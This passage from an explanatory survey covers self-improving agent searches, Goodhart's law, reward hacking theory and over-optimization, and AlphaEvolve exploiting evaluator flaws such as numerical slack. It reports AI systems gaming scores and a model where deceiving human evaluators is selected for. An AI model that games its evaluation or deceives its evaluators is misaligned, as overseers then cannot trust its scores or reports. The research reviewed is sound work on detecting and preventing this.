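Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation falls to 0.51 on SWE-bench Verified and rises to 0.87 on Polyglot, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The descendant with the best score may also have been lucky. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse, because easy tasks finish sooner.

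In the main comparison, all three methods started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine did best on both benchmarks, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified is only two tasks out of 60. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the clade score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing a weak agent after a few tasks, and it creates and tests agents in parallel, which probably accounts for much of the time saved.

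A longer run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also improved on tasks it had never seen, so the search did not merely fit the agent to its tests. On the part of SWE-bench Lite that doesn't overlap with SWE-bench Verified, it solved 40.1% of tasks, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same language model.

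### When selection fails to raise fitness

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies lineages over an unlimited number of generations. In his model, each program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. A program's fitness is the amount its descendants receive. Long-term success depends on the lineage exponent,

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s},$$

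where Z_n(s) is the size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the lineage's average growth factor per generation.

Suppose program X has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, X's lineage is twice as large as Y's. After ten, X's lineage still has size 2, while Y's has size 1.5⁹, or about 38. X's lineage is shrinking toward zero as a share of the population, even though X had a higher fitness than Y.

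In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem guarantees that a population's average fitness rises when there is no mutation. Harris shows that this guarantee can fail for programs that design their successors. If each program designs exactly one successor, slightly worse than itself, fitness falls forever because there are no alternatives to select from.

Fitness rises to its highest reachable value, f\*, if it is bounded and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Suppose f\* = 2 and η = 0.1. Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. The rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.9, because at least a tenth of the offspring of any unlocked program with a fitness above 1.9 join the locked group, leaving a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked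 group therefore comes to make up nearly all of the population, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2. An archive of earlier agents offers similar protection, since a good agent remains available even if all its children are worse.

High fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two evolve independently and the conditions above hold, both rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, fitness approaches 12, which requires maximizing both.

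The result assumes that deception helps a program gain computing power. If evaluators usually caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. The model also leaves out communication between programs and any response by people to what they observe. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

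### Testing the evaluator

Some tasks, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no objective test that a program can run, so a search for better paper-writing agents needs a human or a model as its evaluator. A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful once most candidates satisfy it. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that self-improving agents are normally designed on the assumption that a reliable measure exists. Their method develops the measure along with the agents' skills.

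*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the Huxley-Gödel search to improve the evaluators as well as the agents. It divides the search into periods and keeps one evaluator fixed within each, so all agents face the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if its cautious score on these examples is higher.

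If every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within δ of its true accuracy on the examples, a replacement can be at most 2δ less accurate than its predecessor. The worst case occurs when the estimate is δ too high for the new evaluator and δ too low for the old one. With δ = 0.02, the largest possible loss is 4 percentage points.

After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that the old one influenced. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, Iacob and colleagues found that a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. Some agents have to be evaluated again after the deletion, so the periods between replacements get longer as the search goes on. If each period ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, the repeated work is at most twice the total budget.

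On DeepSWE, a recent coding benchmark, the search produced an agent that solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search that used only the benchmark's tests. The first search both added a code reviewer and let it evolve, so some of the gain may come from having a reviewer at all.

For paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's agent and 21.8% from an agent developed with a fixed evaluator at a similar cost. One reviewer came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of its papers on average. The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. The best agent had a higher average mark than a hand-designed prover (4.33 out of 7 against 4.07) but received full marks on fewer problems (48.3% against 55.0%).

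An evaluator can do well on the fixed examples and still misjudge the agents' own work. Iacob and colleagues found that some reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. They therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The human-labelled examples kept the new reviewers from rejecting everything, and the search found one that was about equally strict with both kinds of paper. This correction treats the old reviewer's acceptances as mistakes, so it could also penalise machine-written work that deserved acceptance.

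## Why a proxy parts from the objective when it is optimized

A cyclist who is getting closer to a place is usually on the way there, so getting closer is a good sign of progress. It stopped being one when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for getting closer to its target, because the agent learned to ride in circles.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimization breaks the link between a score and a goal. The search examples here are illustrations.

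- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for the error in it. If a search tests 1,000 programs on ten tasks each and keeps the best, it will probably keep one that was lucky.
- Extremal: optimization leads to extreme scores, where the usual relationship no longer holds. Tree weight is a reasonable guide when SCIP chooses the branches. But a search for the branching rule with the highest tree weight after 20 nodes would favour rules that split off one easy case at a time and leave most of the work undone.
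- Causal: the designer raises the score in a way that bypasses the goal. Proof attempts with many lemmas might succeed more often, because a prover that is on the right track proves more lemmas. A script that added twenty trivial lemmas to every attempt would raise the count but not the chance of success.
- Adversarial: another agent, with its own goal, exploits the score. If the designer pays the prover for each lemma, the prover may learn to add the trivial ones itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

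These variants often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat. Both are right, because a designer can't remove the gap between score and value but can predict it.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose a candidate's score is M = V + E, where V is its true value and E is an error. The two are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1). A candidate that scores 4 then has an average value of 2. V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so for a given score m their averages are equal. They also add up to m, so

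$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}.$$

The table shows the average result of choosing the candidate with the highest score.

| Number of candidates | Its score | Its true value | Value of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner will be worse than its score indicates, but searching longer still helps. However many candidates there are, choosing by the noisy score achieves about 71% of what choosing by a perfect score would.

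Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal distributions with other variances. If both averages are 0, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = m \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

The remedy is to multiply each score by this fraction before comparing candidates. This can change which candidate wins only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose candidate A scores 3.0 on one evaluation, and candidate B averages 2.4 over four independent evaluations, which cuts the variance of its error to 1/4. A's expected value is 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 and B's is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, so B is the better choice. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes a similar correction with its cautious final scores.

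The designer needs to know how noisy each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) estimates this from two spreads. The first is among several networks' predictions of an action's value, and it is large where the agent has little experience. The second is among different people's ratings of the same action, which were simulated in the experiments. The agent gives less weight to rewards where either spread is large. Compared with nine other methods, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included small grid worlds and simulated walking robots. It also kept safety violations near zero when Singha added 10–30% noise to the ratings.

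The method assumes that the networks or the raters will disagree where the reward is badly wrong. That assumption fails if they all make the same mistake. In the middle of a chess exchange, for example, evaluators that count pieces will all score White as a queen ahead, even if Black can recapture on the next move.

### When the errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors have light tails, so an error above 10 practically never occurs. With heavy tails, very large errors are uncommon but do occur. For example, the chance of an error above x might fall as 1/x², so that one candidate in 100 has an error above 10 and one in a trillion has an error above a million. In a search for fast programs, a faulty timer that occasionally reports a running time of almost zero could produce errors like this.

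If the true value still has a standard normal distribution, a score of 100 must be almost entirely error. The density of these errors falls as 1/x³, so at a large score m, each extra unit of value makes the error needed to reach that score more likely by a fraction of about 3/m. The average true value is therefore also about 3/m, which is 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100. Among the highest scores, the average value falls as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives the general result that score and goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

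If the error is independent of the value, the search does no worse on average than picking at random, because a more valuable candidate is at least as likely to be selected as a less valuable one. Heavy-tailed error can make the search useless, but the search does harm only if high scores go with low value.

A common precaution is to penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the policy before training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new policy than under the reference, and average over the new policy's outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that whether the penalty protects the objective depends on the tails of the proxy's error distribution.

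Penalizing divergence from the original policy works when the errors are normal. If the penalty is β per unit of divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^{M/β}, where M is the proxy score. In the example with standard normal value and error, this raises the average of both by 1/β, so half of the increase in the proxy score is an increase in true value, and a weaker penalty gives a higher true value.

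With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very large proxy reward while staying close to the reference. Suppose it makes outputs with errors above a million a billion times more likely, raising their probability to 1/1,000, and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence from the reference is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹) ≈ 0.02, but the average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, and the true value hardly changes. If the errors were standard normal, giving the same probability to errors above 10 would raise the average reward by only 0.01, and the divergence would be about 0.045.

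Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart, although training in that case leaves the policy no worse than before. They measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources may have heavy-tailed error, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

The chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to such a shift than the KL divergence. It is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs, where L is the new policy's probability of producing an output divided by the reference policy's. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

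### When a proxy is safe to optimize

The examples so far treat the error as random. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked instead whether a proxy could be safe however the agent optimizes it. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

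where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. If no two policies have opposite rankings in this way, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose rooms at random. Any difference in proxy score is then at least 1 point, so the kitchen's 1 point can cancel the difference but not reverse it.

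This guarantee fails if policies can make random choices. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, earning 1 point under both rewards. A second policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The second policy earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the first policy even though its true reward is higher.

The theorem generalizes this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set has some volume: around at least one policy, it includes every small change to the probabilities of actions. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives all its policies the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. (The paper's abstract omits the case of identical rankings and says that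 one of the rewards must be constant.)

A policy's total reward, under either the proxy or the objective, is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the two sums don't rank policies identically, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and any set of policies with volume contains two policies that differ by such a change. Limiting the set to policies within some small distance of the highest proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still have volume.

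The opposite holds for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. If at least two of them differ in how often they take some action, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

Potential-based shaping passes even the strict test, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. Most other substitute scores for a search will fail it. But the definition is very demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a disagreement even if it involves a policy that no training run would find. They cite experiments in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so optimizing a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking.

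### Why more optimization can lower the true reward

Training on a proxy often improves the objective for a while before making it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. In a simplified version, an agent spends at most ten hours in total, x on easy cases and y on hard ones. The objective is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y.

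| Stage | Easy | Hard | Proxy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All ten hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the agent has unused hours, the proxy rises most steeply if the agent adds two hours of easy cases for every hour of hard ones, which also raises the objective. Once all ten hours are in use, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing hard cases with easy ones, which lowers the objective.

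In general, a policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's are less than 90 degrees apart, and training starts inside the solid, training initially improves both as it follows the proxy's direction. When training reaches a face of the solid, it has to continue along that face, which may lower the true reward. As training goes on, its direction turns further from the proxy's, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows.

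Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimizing a proxy affects the true reward in grid worlds, random environments and search trees up to nine levels deep. They varied the settings and the distance between the proxy and the true reward, collecting 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their remedy is to stop before any plausible true reward begins to fall. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step satisfies

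$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|.$$

Here J is the proxy's total, η is the policy's position in the solid, and ‖R‖ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise in any direction. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. When this gain is too small, the step points so far from the proxy's direction that some reward within θ of the proxy would fall.

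In the example, the proxy can rise by at most √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance, but along the wall it rises by only 0.71, or 32% of that rate. The threshold for stopping is the sine of the angle between the two rewards, which is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60%. Since 32% is below it, the agent stops at 6 easy hours and 4 hard ones, where the objective reaches its peak of 14. If the designer had been sure that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 26%, and training would have continued.

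The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against a fall in every reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. If the objective in the example had been 2x + 1.5y, stopping at the wall would have given 18 instead of the 20 available at the end.

The designer also has to estimate θ, for example by comparing the proxy with expert judgments on some cases. If the estimate is too small, the rule may give no protection, and if it is too large, training stops sooner than necessary.

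### Over-optimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall, using language models from the GPT-3 series. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train much smaller proxy models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

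They tried two methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gains in gold reward closely fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

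where α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. For best-of-n, they used log n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence, so d grows very slowly with n.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing the best of 10 answers gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.02 with a million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

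Random (regressional) error can't explain these curves, since the true value keeps rising with the score when errors are normally distributed. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

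They didn't find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since supplied one. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. They proved that after M comparisons, no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

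$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit, σ√(2K), is the most that any policy can gain by moving that far, even if the rewards are known exactly. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no useful information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed, the best is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Aouad and colleagues also constructed sets of comparisons for which an optimized proxy comes within a constant factor of the bound.

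For example, if p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons make the second limit about 3.9σ, and increasing the divergence above 7.6 cannot raise it. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 14%, so the designer should let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of the logarithm explained 97–99% of the variation in the gains.

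The bound explains why gains level off, but not why they sometimes fall. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that allows for four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Wahi also explains why distance from the starting policy is an unreliable measure of danger. A proxy that adds 5 points to every answer is harmless, even though every score is wrong, because the ranking is still correct. But if the original model already exploits a flaw in the proxy occasionally, a small shift can make it do so often.

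### Training against every plausible objective

A designer can guard against many possible errors at once by training a policy to do well under every objective consistent with the evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does this for all rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy, measured on the states and actions that a reference policy visits.

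For simplicity, rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Then

$$R = rP + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,Q,$$

where Q is the part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose the new policy earns an average proxy reward of g, and its chi-squared divergence from the reference is χ², measured on how often each policy takes each action in each state. In the worst case, Q takes its lowest values exactly where the new policy now spends more of its time, and its average falls to −√(χ² − g²). The improvement in the true reward is therefore at least

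$$r g - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

Training maximizes this guaranteed improvement instead of g. With r = 0.8, a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 1.5 has a guaranteed improvement of 0.38. A policy that changes its behaviour more, with g = 1.5 and χ² = 5, gets a higher proxy reward but has a guaranteed improvement of 0.21. The penalty depends on χ² − g², the part of the change in behaviour that doesn't contribute to the proxy reward. An earlier method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), penalizes the whole change.

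In five test environments, Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's. Their policies' rewards were also higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, a version of their method shows which features the worst-case reward depends on, so a designer can see where the policy is vulnerable.

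The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing outside what the reference policy sometimes does. Beyond that range, the correlation provides no information, and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. This seriously limits a search meant to find something new. The designer must also choose r. A low value gives more protection but makes less use of the proxy, and a value that is too high makes the guarantee invalid.

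### How bad is the result?

ORPO comes from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking differently from Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw's definition, optimizing a correlated proxy counts as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. For the agent that divides its time between easy and hard cases, the proxy is hackable in Skalse's sense, and the objective falls from 14 to 10 late in training. But the objective began at 6, so if the starting policy is the reference, the agent has not hacked its reward in Laidlaw's sense.

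Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theory often compares an agent with the best possible one, and so can't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. Hackability has the same limitation, since it depends only on whether two rewards rank some pair of policies differently, not on how much the difference matters.

They propose two reference points. The first, the baseline value, is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. A result below it means the agent has done harm, but that harm could be as small as a robot knocking over a vase. They therefore set the second point, the orthogonal value, much lower. It is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences, such as a world whose state changes at random at every step. The closer the result is to this point, the more the agent has undone of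 what made the world good for people.

For example, suppose a company's software is worth 100 if nobody deploys a coding agent, and files of random characters would be worth 0. An agent that leaves the software worth 120 when 150 was possible is suboptimal but useful. One that leaves it worth 97 has done minor damage, and one that leaves it worth 5 has destroyed nearly all its value. A hackable proxy could lead to any of these results, but in exact branch-and-bound a bad branching score can only waste time, however much its errors multiply down the tree.

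Philosophers have also asked what goes wrong when people pursue a proxy. A proxy leaves things out by definition, but that can be an advantage, because the full objective may be too complicated to use. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable result of optimizing a compressed version of human goals. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when this is true.

Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the objective depends on several features and the proxy on only some of them. Improving any feature uses limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes.

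This needn't be harmful. In Neth's example, the objective is x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither feature can go below 0, and the proxy is x alone. For a program, x might be speed and y readability. Maximizing the proxy ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. From a start of (3, 3), where the total is 6, this is a loss of 1.75. From (2, 2), where the total is 4, it is a gain of 0.25, though still short of the best possible total of about 6.64.

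Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that the loss can become arbitrarily large under a technical condition. Neth objects that their result assumes the features missing from the proxy can fall far enough, which may not be true. Neth also objects that the result excludes any objective with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for those objectives too.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When both hold, optimizing the proxy as far as possible makes things worse than doing nothing. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) does not. The condition is plausible for anything that already works reasonably well in ways nobody has measured. However, the result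 covers only where optimization ends, not how soon the harm begins.

One repair Neth considers is switching to a new proxy whenever the old one stops working. In theory this can reach the best state, but it requires measuring every feature and how much each matters, and designers usually need a proxy because they lack those measurements. Another is stopping when things get worse, which requires only knowing whether the objective is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, because changes in the objective may be delayed or have other causes.

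## Language models searching against a score

A score can differ from the objective even in a problem that seems to need no proxy, such as packing circles more tightly, where a short program can check an arrangement and measure it. This is because the program works with rounded numbers and checks only what its author thought of. Language models now run many searches of this kind, and they are very good at finding places where the score and the objective differ.

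### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, is an evolutionary search over computer programs. As Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which the system can't modify. The search then repeats a loop:

1. Pick some of the better programs found so far.
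2. Ask a language model to rewrite them.
3. Run each new program and score its output.
4. Add the new programs to the population, where those with high scores are more likely to become parents.

The score changes only the population of programs. The language model itself stays the same.

Searching over programs makes sense because many good mathematical objects have a short description. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph with 50 vertices, no triangles, no cycles of length four and as many edges as possible. A search that adds or removes one edge at a time can get stuck on any of many irregular graphs that no small change improves. A short program can generate the best graph but few of these irregular ones.

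A call to a language model is slow, though, and a computer can test a huge number of graphs in the same time. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly evolved programs that search for an object instead of outputting one directly. Each program starts from the best object found so far, searches for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds.

This makes a program's score depend on when it runs. Suppose an early program improves an object from 50 to 90, and a later one improves another from 99 to 99.1. The later program gets the higher score, although it improved its object much less. These scores are enough if the user wants only the object, but they don't show which program is better at searching.

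### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team typically needed a day or two.

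One of the improvements was to the problem of marking as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle. The best earlier arrangement had 110 points. Its discoverers suspected that 112 was possible but hadn't found a way in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after Georgiev and colleagues gave it the hint that the best arrangements were probably almost symmetrical.

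Advice could matter as much as the score. In a search for certain small sets of points (Nikodym sets), AlphaEvolve at first found only weak constructions. When the team told it that a construction of a particular smaller size existed, without saying how to build it or changing the evaluator, the search improved at once and eventually reached that size.

### Scores that register a near miss

Georgiev and colleagues found that continuous scores sometimes guided the search better than discrete ones. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, but it is the same whether the cylinders miss by a hair or by a mile. They instead minimized a sum over all pairs,

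$$L = \sum_{i<j} (2 - d_{ij})^2,$$

where d_ij is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, which is 2 when they touch. If all 21 distances are 2.1, L is 0.21. If they are all 2.001, L is 0.000021. The number of touching pairs is 0 in both cases.

AlphaEvolve got L down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. That isn't zero, so a proof would have to show that an exact solution lies nearby, as mathematicians had already done for seven cylinders. With eight cylinders, the search could not get L below 0.003, which suggests but doesn't prove that eight is impossible.

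A small remaining error can also be impossible to remove. In another problem, the aim was to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points in the plane so that no k of them form a convex polygon. The score was the number of such polygons. For each k up to 8, AlphaEvolve reduced it to one. With k = 6, for example, it placed 17 points that contain a single convex hexagon. Mathematicians had already proved that any 17 points, no three of them on a line, contain at least one convex hexagon, so the score could not reach zero.

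Bäuerle and colleagues describe a user who wanted a small number of hyperplanes (higher-dimensional planes) to slice every edge in a geometric problem. The search stalled because the score changed only in whole numbers and so missed smaller improvements. The user considered partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The developers suggested combining partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge.

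The necessary size of the penalty depends on the range of the rest of the score. For example, Georgiev and colleagues searched for a large subset of the numbers from 1 to N in which every pair satisfies a rule. The score was the subset's share of the N numbers, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The share is at most 1 and each broken pair subtracts 1, so only a valid subset can have a positive score. Invalid subsets can still have different scores, which helps guide the search.

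Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that a penalty that is too small may have no effect on the search, and recommends increasing it substantially. When a score adds up several parts, finding the right weights may take two or three trial runs.

### Exploiting numerical slack

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance from it. Tao (2025), one of the mathematicians involved, describes AlphaEvolve's search for one in *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the 67 problems. When the evaluator accepted distances that were equal only to high numerical precision, AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, so the evaluator counted their distances as equal.

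The team repaired the score by scaling every polygon to the same diameter and dividing each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side, so moving two neighbouring vertices 1,000 times closer together makes the penalty a million times larger. The new score eliminated the false counterexamples. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

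Exact arithmetic eliminates this kind of slack. In a problem about how often points can lie on lines, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is on a line or just beside it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines described by fractions, which a computer can check exactly. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered one of the main known constructions. However, some arrangements of points and lines don't fit on a whole-number grid, so the restricted search can't find them.

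When exact arithmetic isn't practical, the evaluator can use the worst case for anything it hasn't checked. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. If the evaluator checks the shape's position only at certain moments, a shape can pass every check but cut through the wall between checks. Tao describes a score that counts only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best sofa for the original problem and found new designs for variants, including a three-dimensional one.

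With conservative scoring, the result depends on how far the sofa turns between checks. If it turns 1°, a point 1.5 units from the centre of rotation moves about 0.026 units, and the evaluator has to allow for that movement. With steps of 0.05°, the point moves only about 0.0013 units, so the evaluator can accept more of the sofa.

The effect on real results can be large. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reevaluates AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional sofa, whose published volume was at least 1.81. The table shows the volume the evaluator could certify for the same motion under different settings.

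| Size of grid cells | Steps in the motion | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Fine | 1.7595 |
| 0.002 | Coarse | 1.7701 |
| 0.002 | Fine | 1.8179 |

All three figures are valid lower bounds, so none of them is a false success. But a new design certified at 1.80 with coarse settings could be better than this one despite its lower score, so only scores computed with the same settings are comparable.

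The rerun also uncovered a bug that assigns zero volume to any motion containing a step without rotation. The bug can't cause a bad sofa to be certified, but it could make a search discard good ones. Scores that are too low are easy to miss because the search moves on to other candidates, and designers usually look for scores that are too high.

### Faulty evaluators in practice

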